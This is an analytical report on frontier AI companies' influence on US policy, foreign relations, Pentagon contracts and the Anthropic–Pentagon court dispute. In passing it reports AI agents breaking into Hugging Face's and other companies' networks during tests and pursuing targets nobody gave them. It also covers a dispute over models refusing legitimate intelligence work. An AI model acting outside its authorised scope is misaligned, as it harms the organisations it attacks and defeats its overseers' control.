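OpenAI's position has changed noticeably. In a March 2025 submission, it asked for "the freedom to innovate in the national interest" and for a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government in place of burdensome state laws. It justified most of these requests by pointing to the rivalry with China. It also called the right to train on copyrighted works under the fair use doctrine "a matter of national security", citing DeepSeek's progress, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office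 of Science & Technology Policy* (2025). Google made similar requests and complained that copyright and privacy laws could impede access to training data, as Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) reported.

By July 2026 OpenAI held that accountable democratic institutions, not unaccountable regimes or "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. It now supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes a programme, started in August, to give oversight bodies the expertise and tools to follow national security uses of AI. The company engaged Kris, the former Justice Department official, to help facilitate work on the principles, so he is not entirely detached from the subject.

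The two positions are closer than they look, because a company can want Congress to decide about surveillance and still want federal officials not to interfere with its training data. But in 2025 OpenAI used competition with China to argue for fewer constraints on itself, while the 2026 principles are about constraints on the government's use of its products, which burden OpenAI much less.

Anthropic asks for more regulation of its own work. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November 2026, would let government agencies or authorised third parties block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei also opposes a broad federal law that would override state laws, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The companies responded differently to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it,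 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

### Conduct that resembles foreign policy

Frontier AI companies now make their own versions of three decisions that states make: which foreigners to trade with, which allies to equip and what to say at the United Nations. They usually do so within limits that the US government sets.

OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models in July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025. It refused service to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or other countries where it offers no service. The rule applied wherever the customer operated, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore was also cut off. Amodei later said the policy cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, which would have been a significant loss for a company taking in $1.4 billion a quarter.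 No American law required the ownership test, so this is one of the clearer cases of a company running its own sanctions policy. The policy also benefits Anthropic commercially by making distillation harder for Chinese rivals.

Data centres are harder to reconcile with the companies' language about democracy. The first project under OpenAI for Countries was in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, where OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in May 2025. xAI followed that November with plans for a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia. In its 2026 principles, OpenAI allows for such partners, conceding that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". Amodei lists undemocratic countries with large data centres among the risks, because a government could seize the machines and the AI running on them. But Anthropic accepted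 money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in 2025, after Amodei had told staff in a leaked memo that it was hard to run a business without such investors. Both Gulf projects need American chips, and therefore American export licences.

OpenAI also chooses which governments get its strongest tools for cyber defence. In the month before it published the principles, it set up special access for Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions. Any US administration might have chosen much the same list, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI has an independent foreign policy. It would be better evidence if a company supplied a government that the US administration disliked.

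The companies departed most clearly from Washington's line at the United Nations. On 23 September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefed the Security Council at a meeting France convened. Altman told the council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards, ways for states to verify one another's commitments and a system for reporting incidents, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*.

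The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Two American executives were asking an international body for cooperation that their president had just disparaged. He could not easily have stopped them, but neither executive could commit the United States to anything.

Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told the council that company rules meant to keep dangerous abilities from attackers had also restricted his company when it was defending itself. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face used a Chinese model in its response because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026).

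### Whether talk of a race serves the companies

Many critics think the companies promote the idea of a race with China because it benefits them. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight to win the race. He argues that this makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation, and faster innovation improves security more than the loss of oversight harms it. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the idea of a lasting lead, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If every country makes this sacrifice, each removes its safeguards and none keeps an advantage for long.

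The argument about leads is persuasive for abilities that are published or easily copied, but a benchmark gap does not measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which is where chips matter. His second point relies on evidence from other industries, such as car makers under environmental standards, and is less certain to apply in a field where the order of the leaders can change in a few months.

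Technology companies have long used the story of a race with China for commercial ends. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors, while they were investigating how Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold data services to the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Both examples come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which accepts that some people who tell this story believe it. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy (OpenAI, 2025), all of which the company itself needs in enormous amounts.

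A commercial motive does not make a company's argument false, and the charge of self-interest fits some companies better than others. It fits the 2025 submissions from OpenAI and Google, which linked competition with China to lighter rules for themselves. Anthropic uses the same competition to argue for chip controls while also asking for regulation. Critics attribute this to a different commercial motive, saying the company stokes fear to limit competition. But if asking for less regulation and asking for more both count as evidence of greed, the charge does not help distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones. Decisions that lose money are more informative. Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned customers, and it refused Pentagon terms at the risk of losing a contract and much other government business. Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term harm to itself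 and sometimes doesn't.

### Calls for a slower pace

In September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that in the attack on Hugging Face, a large group of agents had pursued targets that nobody had given them. Amodei proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators as well.

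Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leader. The suspicion is fair, but it does not explain why three of Anthropic's rivals backed the idea.

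Alongside Amodei's November sequel, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to safety and alignment work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help to develop the next one, though the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose is 60 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's share price proves little, but the rise weakens any claim that the delay was a sacrifice.

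Others think the plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, disputed that kind of reasoning before the Security Council. He said that "the race is not a law of nature" but the product of the companies' own choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman partly conceded the point at the same meeting, saying that companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again.

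Neither the US nor the Chinese government, whose cooperation Amodei needs, has welcomed the plan. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei labelled it a "grave danger", and that a warning about what both sides stand to lose would work better.

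*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei also acknowledges that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. There is no agreed measure of that lead, and Anthropic attributes much of China's progress to smuggling and distillation, which are hard to observe. Officials deciding how much delay is safe for the country would therefore depend heavily on estimates from the companies whose products they were delaying.

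## What contracts and deployments show

A contract is firmer evidence than a company statement, because two parties with different interests have to agree on the wording and either can hold the other to it. Outsiders knew little about the Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies until September 2026, when The Intercept published more than 400 pages of related documents. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) explains that the news site sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has put the documents online. They cover the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments.

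Contract documents can show what each side promised, how much money the government set aside and what kinds of work it had in mind, but not whether a model changed an officer's decision or the outcome of a battle. Evidence about actual use comes mostly from officials speaking on the record and from anonymous sources in news reports. Officials know more than outsiders but want their programmes to look successful, and readers can rarely check what an anonymous source was in a position to see.

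### What the companies agreed to build

Each company agreed to build prototype AI tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The applications include "warfighting," automated decision-making, logistics, and intelligence. Biddle reports that the tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks are based on these prototypes.

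At the time, one official described the work more modestly, telling Breaking Defense (2025) that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows", which the outlet likened to virtual assistants that complete mundane tasks with little supervision. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which made the awards, mentioned warfighting, intelligence and office systems in its announcement (CDAO, 2025) but did not name specific missions. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a broadly worded prototype agreement lets the buyer decide later whether it wants help with military tasks such as targeting or administrative ones such as travel claims. The scope of the agreements therefore shows what the Pentagon could ask for, which may be much more than it received.

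The widely quoted figure of $200 million per company is a ceiling. HigherGov, a database of public contract records, shows that the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of the award, about 1 per cent of the announced value. It lists the same sum for Anthropic. OpenAI's award came in June 2025, a month before the Pentagon announced all four together. By March 2026 the Pentagon had raised the recorded potential value of OpenAI's agreement by one dollar and extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027.

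The companies may have earned more than these entries show, since later spending could appear under other contracts, go through resellers or sit in classified budgets. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, signed a $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. This is more than the recorded commitment under the much better-known prototype agreement. The sums the Pentagon committed are a better starting point than the contract ceilings for estimating how much money it could use as leverage over these companies.

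All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision that sets up a two-way exchange between the company and the Pentagon. Ordinary software suppliers learn only what they need to support their product, but the Pentagon wanted these companies to learn about its work. CDAO said in 2025 that it hoped the awards would help them understand national security needs. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of machine learning, told The Intercept that the documents appeared to be the first to spell out the extent of this collaboration. She described company engineers as working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The clause is good evidence of close collaboration, but it does not show that the collaboration produced any particular targeting system.

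The companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon about the dangers of their own future products. The contracts scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", on the grounds that frontier AI companies have a clear view of upcoming technology and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise". In AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest and lets them decide questions of life and death. She also points out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during tests, which makes her doubt that their developers are fit to design the safeguards.

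Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, though the Pentagon has few other sources of information about unreleased models. The advice is less worrying if officials treat it as one input and commission independent tests, which is roughly what Khlaaf wants. Even so, a company that forecasts threats for its customer has some influence over what the customer buys next.

The government blacked out large parts of many pages, and the set includes only one contract for use on classified networks, OpenAI's. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. The documents therefore cover the prototype stage more fully than the deployments that followed.

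### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train commercial models to decline some requests. OpenAI's public chatbot, for instance, refuses to help plan specific attacks or choose targets for strikes, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. One of the released documents, an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, called for special national security models with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

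OpenAI says it never agreed to this wording. Its spokesperson said the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon says no active contract contains it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate page, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the disputed text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer. A Pentagon official then suggested that there might be "wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract.

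The signed page proves that the two sides agreed to some text with that number, but not which text. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the whole executed contract, which it has not done. Nobody seriously disputes that the Pentagon made the request, because OpenAI's own explanation depends on it. The request is therefore about as well established as anything in the documents, but it is unproven that OpenAI accepted it.

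It is less clear what the Pentagon meant. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably refers to "little or no safeguards". A milder possibility is that officials were tired of models refusing legitimate work. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The article is an opinion piece and puts the same judge in both the majority and the dissent, so it is a weak source for details. But the problem it describes is plausible, because intelligence analysts have to read violent and secret material, and a model that will not discuss it is little use to them. Anthropic built a version, Claude Gov, for national security customers, so it too accepted that they needed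 something different from the public product.

When a model refuses fewer requests, preventing misuse depends more on other controls. According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's safeguards for the Pentagon combined the model's own refusals with separate monitoring programs, called classifiers, and company engineers who worked with the customer. If a contract banned domestic surveillance but the model rarely refused anything, the ban would depend on monitoring software, engineers or officials noticing a breach. Breaches are harder to notice on a secret network that few people can inspect.

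### GenAI.mil and office work

The most visible deployment is GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon unveiled in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. Officials have confirmed which models are on the portal.

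The three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's category for sensitive but unclassified data. The military's version of ChatGPT is meant for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration. One example, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's work on it, is filling out travel forms. These uses are not close to the battlefield, although logistics matters a great deal in war and a planning document can eventually lead to an operation.

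The portal's usefulness is much harder to judge. The Pentagon claims the portal's users are "cutting many tasks from months to days", according to The Watch, but the claim comes without a measurement, a list of tasks or a comparison with people who did not use the tools. In the same report, Toner, of Georgetown University, says the military often uses AI as civilians do, for rote work that would take people hours or days. The portal is intended for three million people, but far fewer may use it regularly.

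Two anonymous officials gave DefenseScoop quite different accounts of using AI at work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One had told staff that nobody could bring a product into the office without running it through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. The other complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software, build agents or work inside an email inbox. This official paid for Claude at home and claimed that it took 20 minutes to do work that took four hours on government systems. These are anecdotes, and the second may not apply to everyone, since a Pentagon task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents in July. But they suggest that a year after the Pentagon bought "agentic workflows", at least some of its staff had little more than a secure chatbot.

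### Classified networks and the war with Iran

The public knows much less about classified networks, which carry intelligence and operational plans. Until early 2026, Anthropic was the only company whose AI the Pentagon used on these networks, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). The company had a head start. When it announced the 2025 award, it said its first federal deployments had begun more than a year earlier. Some of Anthropic's access came through Palantir, whose Maven Smart System gathers intelligence and other data for the Pentagon. Maven has grown far beyond the drone-footage project that Google abandoned in 2018.

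Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes so often. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified use in early 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement allowed "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The Decoder presumed, without having seen the contracts, that the other seven had accepted OpenAI's terms.

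Members of Congress have also had trouble finding out what the agreements contain. In her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had announced them with virtually no details of the contracts. Although she criticizes the administration and calls the war in Iran illegal, her complaint does not depend on her politics. The Pentagon has confirmed that the eight agreements exist, but whether they contain any limits beyond the law is mostly unknown.

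OpenAI has published parts of its agreement, but even the published wording is open to interpretation. The March 2026 amendment on domestic surveillance prohibits "intentionally" using the system for that purpose and explains that this rules out "deliberate" tracking of Americans. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* argues that those two words could remove much of the protection. Analysts searching a large set of foreign communications will come across Americans they weren't looking for, and it is unclear whether the ban covers what they do next. The amendment is better than having no provision, but its text doesn't make clear how a Pentagon lawyer would apply it to a real database.

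The Pentagon also plans a working group of frontier AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, according to OpenAI. Like the information-sharing clause, the group would give suppliers a regular opportunity to influence how the department thinks about their products. This kind of arrangement would be familiar to defence contractors, so it is not strong evidence that AI companies are a new kind of power.

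Reports conflict about Claude's removal from these networks. The anonymous account comes from a BBC investigation that MyJoyOnline reprinted as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

| Date in 2026 | What people said | Who said it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | The Pentagon will phase out Anthropic's products within six months | Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, in public |
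| 10 September | About 90 per cent of classified work has moved to other models, and the Maven work moved "months ago" | Michael, on the record |
| Late September | The Pentagon is still using Claude for research and intelligence, and in operations against Iran | Several unnamed people, including former officials and contractors |
| 5 October | The Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" | A Pentagon official, in a statement |

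The final statement is well supported. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson repeated it to the trade publication, and it fits Michael's estimate that a tenth of the work was left in September. But the accounts of Maven conflict. Michael had said that all the Maven work had already moved, while the BBC's sources said that Claude was part of Maven and that the Pentagon still used the model widely. Both could be partly right if some copies of Maven switched before others, but nobody has published anything that would settle it. Michael had an obvious interest in making the change look easy. Some of the contractors may also have had commercial interests, but the report does not give enough detail to tell.

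Analysts use Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential military targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers, according to sources cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish summary of the BBC investigation. Some American allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, so Claude may have handled their material too.

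This is the most serious claim about military use in the record, and it rests on unnamed sources. Several people gave the BBC similar accounts, so it is fairly credible that Claude processed intelligence during the war. The BBC does not report how many of Claude's suggested targets were sound, how often analysts rejected them or whether any strike followed from one. Answering those questions would require internal logs and an account of the human decisions. Without them, we can't conclude either that Claude chose targets in Iran or that it only did clerical work.

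The slow removal suggests that the Pentagon had come to depend on the company's tools. Hegseth gave his order one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the Pentagon took a little over seven months to carry it out, missing its own deadline by more than a month. It has not explained the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that such tools "are not just plug and play" and become painful to remove once the military has built them into other systems. The war probably added to the delay, since few commanders want to change software during a campaign.

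Anthropic therefore had some leverage, but only until the Pentagon had a substitute for Claude in place. Michael claimed that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he offered no test results and was not a neutral judge. The switch took seven months, which suggests that a state cannot change suppliers immediately even when several models have similar benchmark scores. According to The Watch, the Pentagon also wants American open-source models as an alternative to China's. These would make it less dependent on any one supplier.

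### Who gets the models that can find software flaws

Frontier AI companies also have power over who gets the models they hold back from general sale. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the first version of its Mythos model, only to selected technology companies and to organisations responsible for critical software. A model that is very good at finding unknown flaws can help a program's owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. If defenders get it first, they have time to make repairs before attackers get something similar.

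Intelligence agencies do not fit neatly into this plan. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* relays reports from early June that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. This evidence is second-hand, and the article only presumes that the purpose was to prepare future offensive operations. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos models throughout the dispute with Anthropic, which makes the reports more plausible but does not confirm what the NSA did with the models.

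If the reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's most sensitive model while Pentagon leaders were calling the company a security risk. This did not strictly breach Hegseth's order, since the six months had not run out. But it suggests that officials considered Mythos valuable enough to keep using despite the dispute, and that they objected more to Anthropic's terms than to the quality of its models.

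OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, gives authorised specialists access to models for examining software, investigating suspicious activity, and developing and testing fixes. Its best-documented government customer outside the United States is the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. UA.News' *OpenAI gives NATO access to AI models for cyber defense* reports that NATO uses up to 300 billion tokens a month under this arrangement, citing an OpenAI statement reported by the Anadolu news agency. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and the total includes both input and output.

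Three hundred billion tokens a month is about 10 billion a day, but that total may overstate how much code is checked, because an agent may read the same code many times and each reading adds to the count. The supplier also gave the figure as an upper limit. It suggests that NATO is doing more than trying out a chatbot, but it does not show how many flaws NATO has found or whether it fixed them before anyone could exploit them. The agency's general manager, Dylan Brown, says the models speed up the search for vulnerabilities and help detect new threats, but he has not published figures comparing the agency's work before and after it began using them.

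OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords 2026, an exercise organised by NATO's cyber defence centre. In a separate training track, participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations. OpenAI stressed that people stayed in control. "Cyber operations" covers more than repairing software, so a programme described as defensive can teach skills with other uses.

The special access OpenAI arranged for European governments and EU institutions in June is weaker evidence than the NATO work. An access agreement shows that OpenAI was willing to supply an agency, but the agency's staff may have made little use of the models or found nothing with them.

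Choosing the recipients gives a company several advantages. It decides which organisations are first to search their systems with the best tools, and those it leaves out may not know how far behind they are. Hugging Face's trouble with restricted American tools in July shows how this can hinder a legitimate defender. The company also builds relationships with agencies that later buy other products, and specialists who have trained on one system may be slow to move to another. NATO at least seems aware of this, as Brown says his agency will study the cost and use of the models so that it can assess competing products.

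The company also gains politically, because a government that wants early access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even while regulating it or arguing with it over a contract. But as with OpenAI's special access in June, the recipients are mostly organisations that Washington would probably have chosen itself. A company would show more independence by withholding such a model from the NSA despite a direct order.

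The Cairo Review argues that restricting access to a model weakens a company's claim to decide for itself. A company that says a model is too dangerous to sell normally accepts that some abilities are too important to treat as ordinary products, which is the main premise of the case for state control. The argument is somewhat incomplete, since someone can believe that access needs limits without believing that a government should set them. But the company still has to explain why its own list of trusted customers is better than a government's. The US government showed that it was ready to write the list itself in June 2026, when it told Anthropic whom to exclude.

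Chinese officials are also likely to see these arrangements differently from the companies. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will come to treat American AI developers as part of a national security project, and a report of the NSA using Mythos against Chinese networks will encourage that view. Anthropic may have limited the release purely for safety, but once an agency has the model, the company has little control over what the agency does with the software flaws it finds. The agency can report a flaw to the software's owner or keep it secret for a future attack, and the company may never learn which it chose.

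## The court record of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Once a military has an AI model running on its own network, the contract is almost the only limit on how it uses the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon spent the winter of 2025–26 arguing about two such limits, and since March 2026 they have argued about the consequences in court. The court record is better evidence than press statements because the government had to produce the documents behind its decisions, and each side's lawyers could challenge the other's account. Most of the facts here come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed events and rules largely for Anthropic.

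### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a usage policy looser than the public one. The agencies' policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. These exclusions were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

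In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Amodei argued about them by email with Michael, the under secretary, from December to March. He argued that existing law on surveillance is inadequate, as he did in his January essay. He objected to autonomous weapons on the technical ground that Claude was not yet reliable enough for work in which a mistake might kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

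In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin wrote that the Pentagon thought it should decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. After that, Michael could hardly grant Anthropic an exception without contradicting Hegseth, his boss.

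Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency.

As the press reported, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to put national defence orders first. He warned that he might use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, according to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account of the meeting the government did not dispute. The legal publication Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday. Hegseth never used the Act,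 so the courts have not had to decide whether it can force a company to supply a model on terms the company has refused.

Amodei published his answer on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The orders of 27 February and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, Donald Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that already depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work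 unrelated to their military contracts.

Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation afterwards, on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

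Other agencies had already cut off Claude, some within hours of Trump's post. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-connected clients, and several billion dollars in 2026.

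### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes at once, and Anthropic had to challenge each use in a different court. It filed both suits on 9 March. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, did not reverse Lin, although press accounts often give that impression by merging the two cases. It has no authority over her court in California, and it was reviewing a decision made under a different law.

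| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where the case went | Lin's federal trial court in California | Straight to the D.C. Circuit |
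| Emergency ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the designation | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin found the designation unlawful | 25 September: the court upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

FASCSA gives an excluded company 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The California case was broader because Anthropic was also challenging Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the conduct of many agencies.

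In March, Lin had called the designation "likely both contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). In August she found that the government had violated section 3252 and Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. But she rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Her ruling also left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and buy from another supplier by lawful means. Hegseth had never withdrawn the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it, which left little to decide on that issue.

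### Whether the supplier must intend harm

Lin decided the matter on the word "adversary" and the history of section 3252. Congress passed the law because it was concerned that suppliers could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its terms openly and kept to them. Lin thought the limits Congress had put on the secretary's power would mean nothing if stubborn bargaining could make a supplier an adversary.

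Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, read FASCSA differently. Anthropic argued that because sabotage and malicious functions are hostile acts, "otherwise manipulate" at the end of the same list must also mean something hostile. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas held that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive and that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever the reason. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to decline certain tasks.

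The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252 or her conclusion that Anthropic had no bad motive, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The two courts applied different statutes, so both could be right about intent.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought FASCSA required the same kind of malice as section 3252 and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

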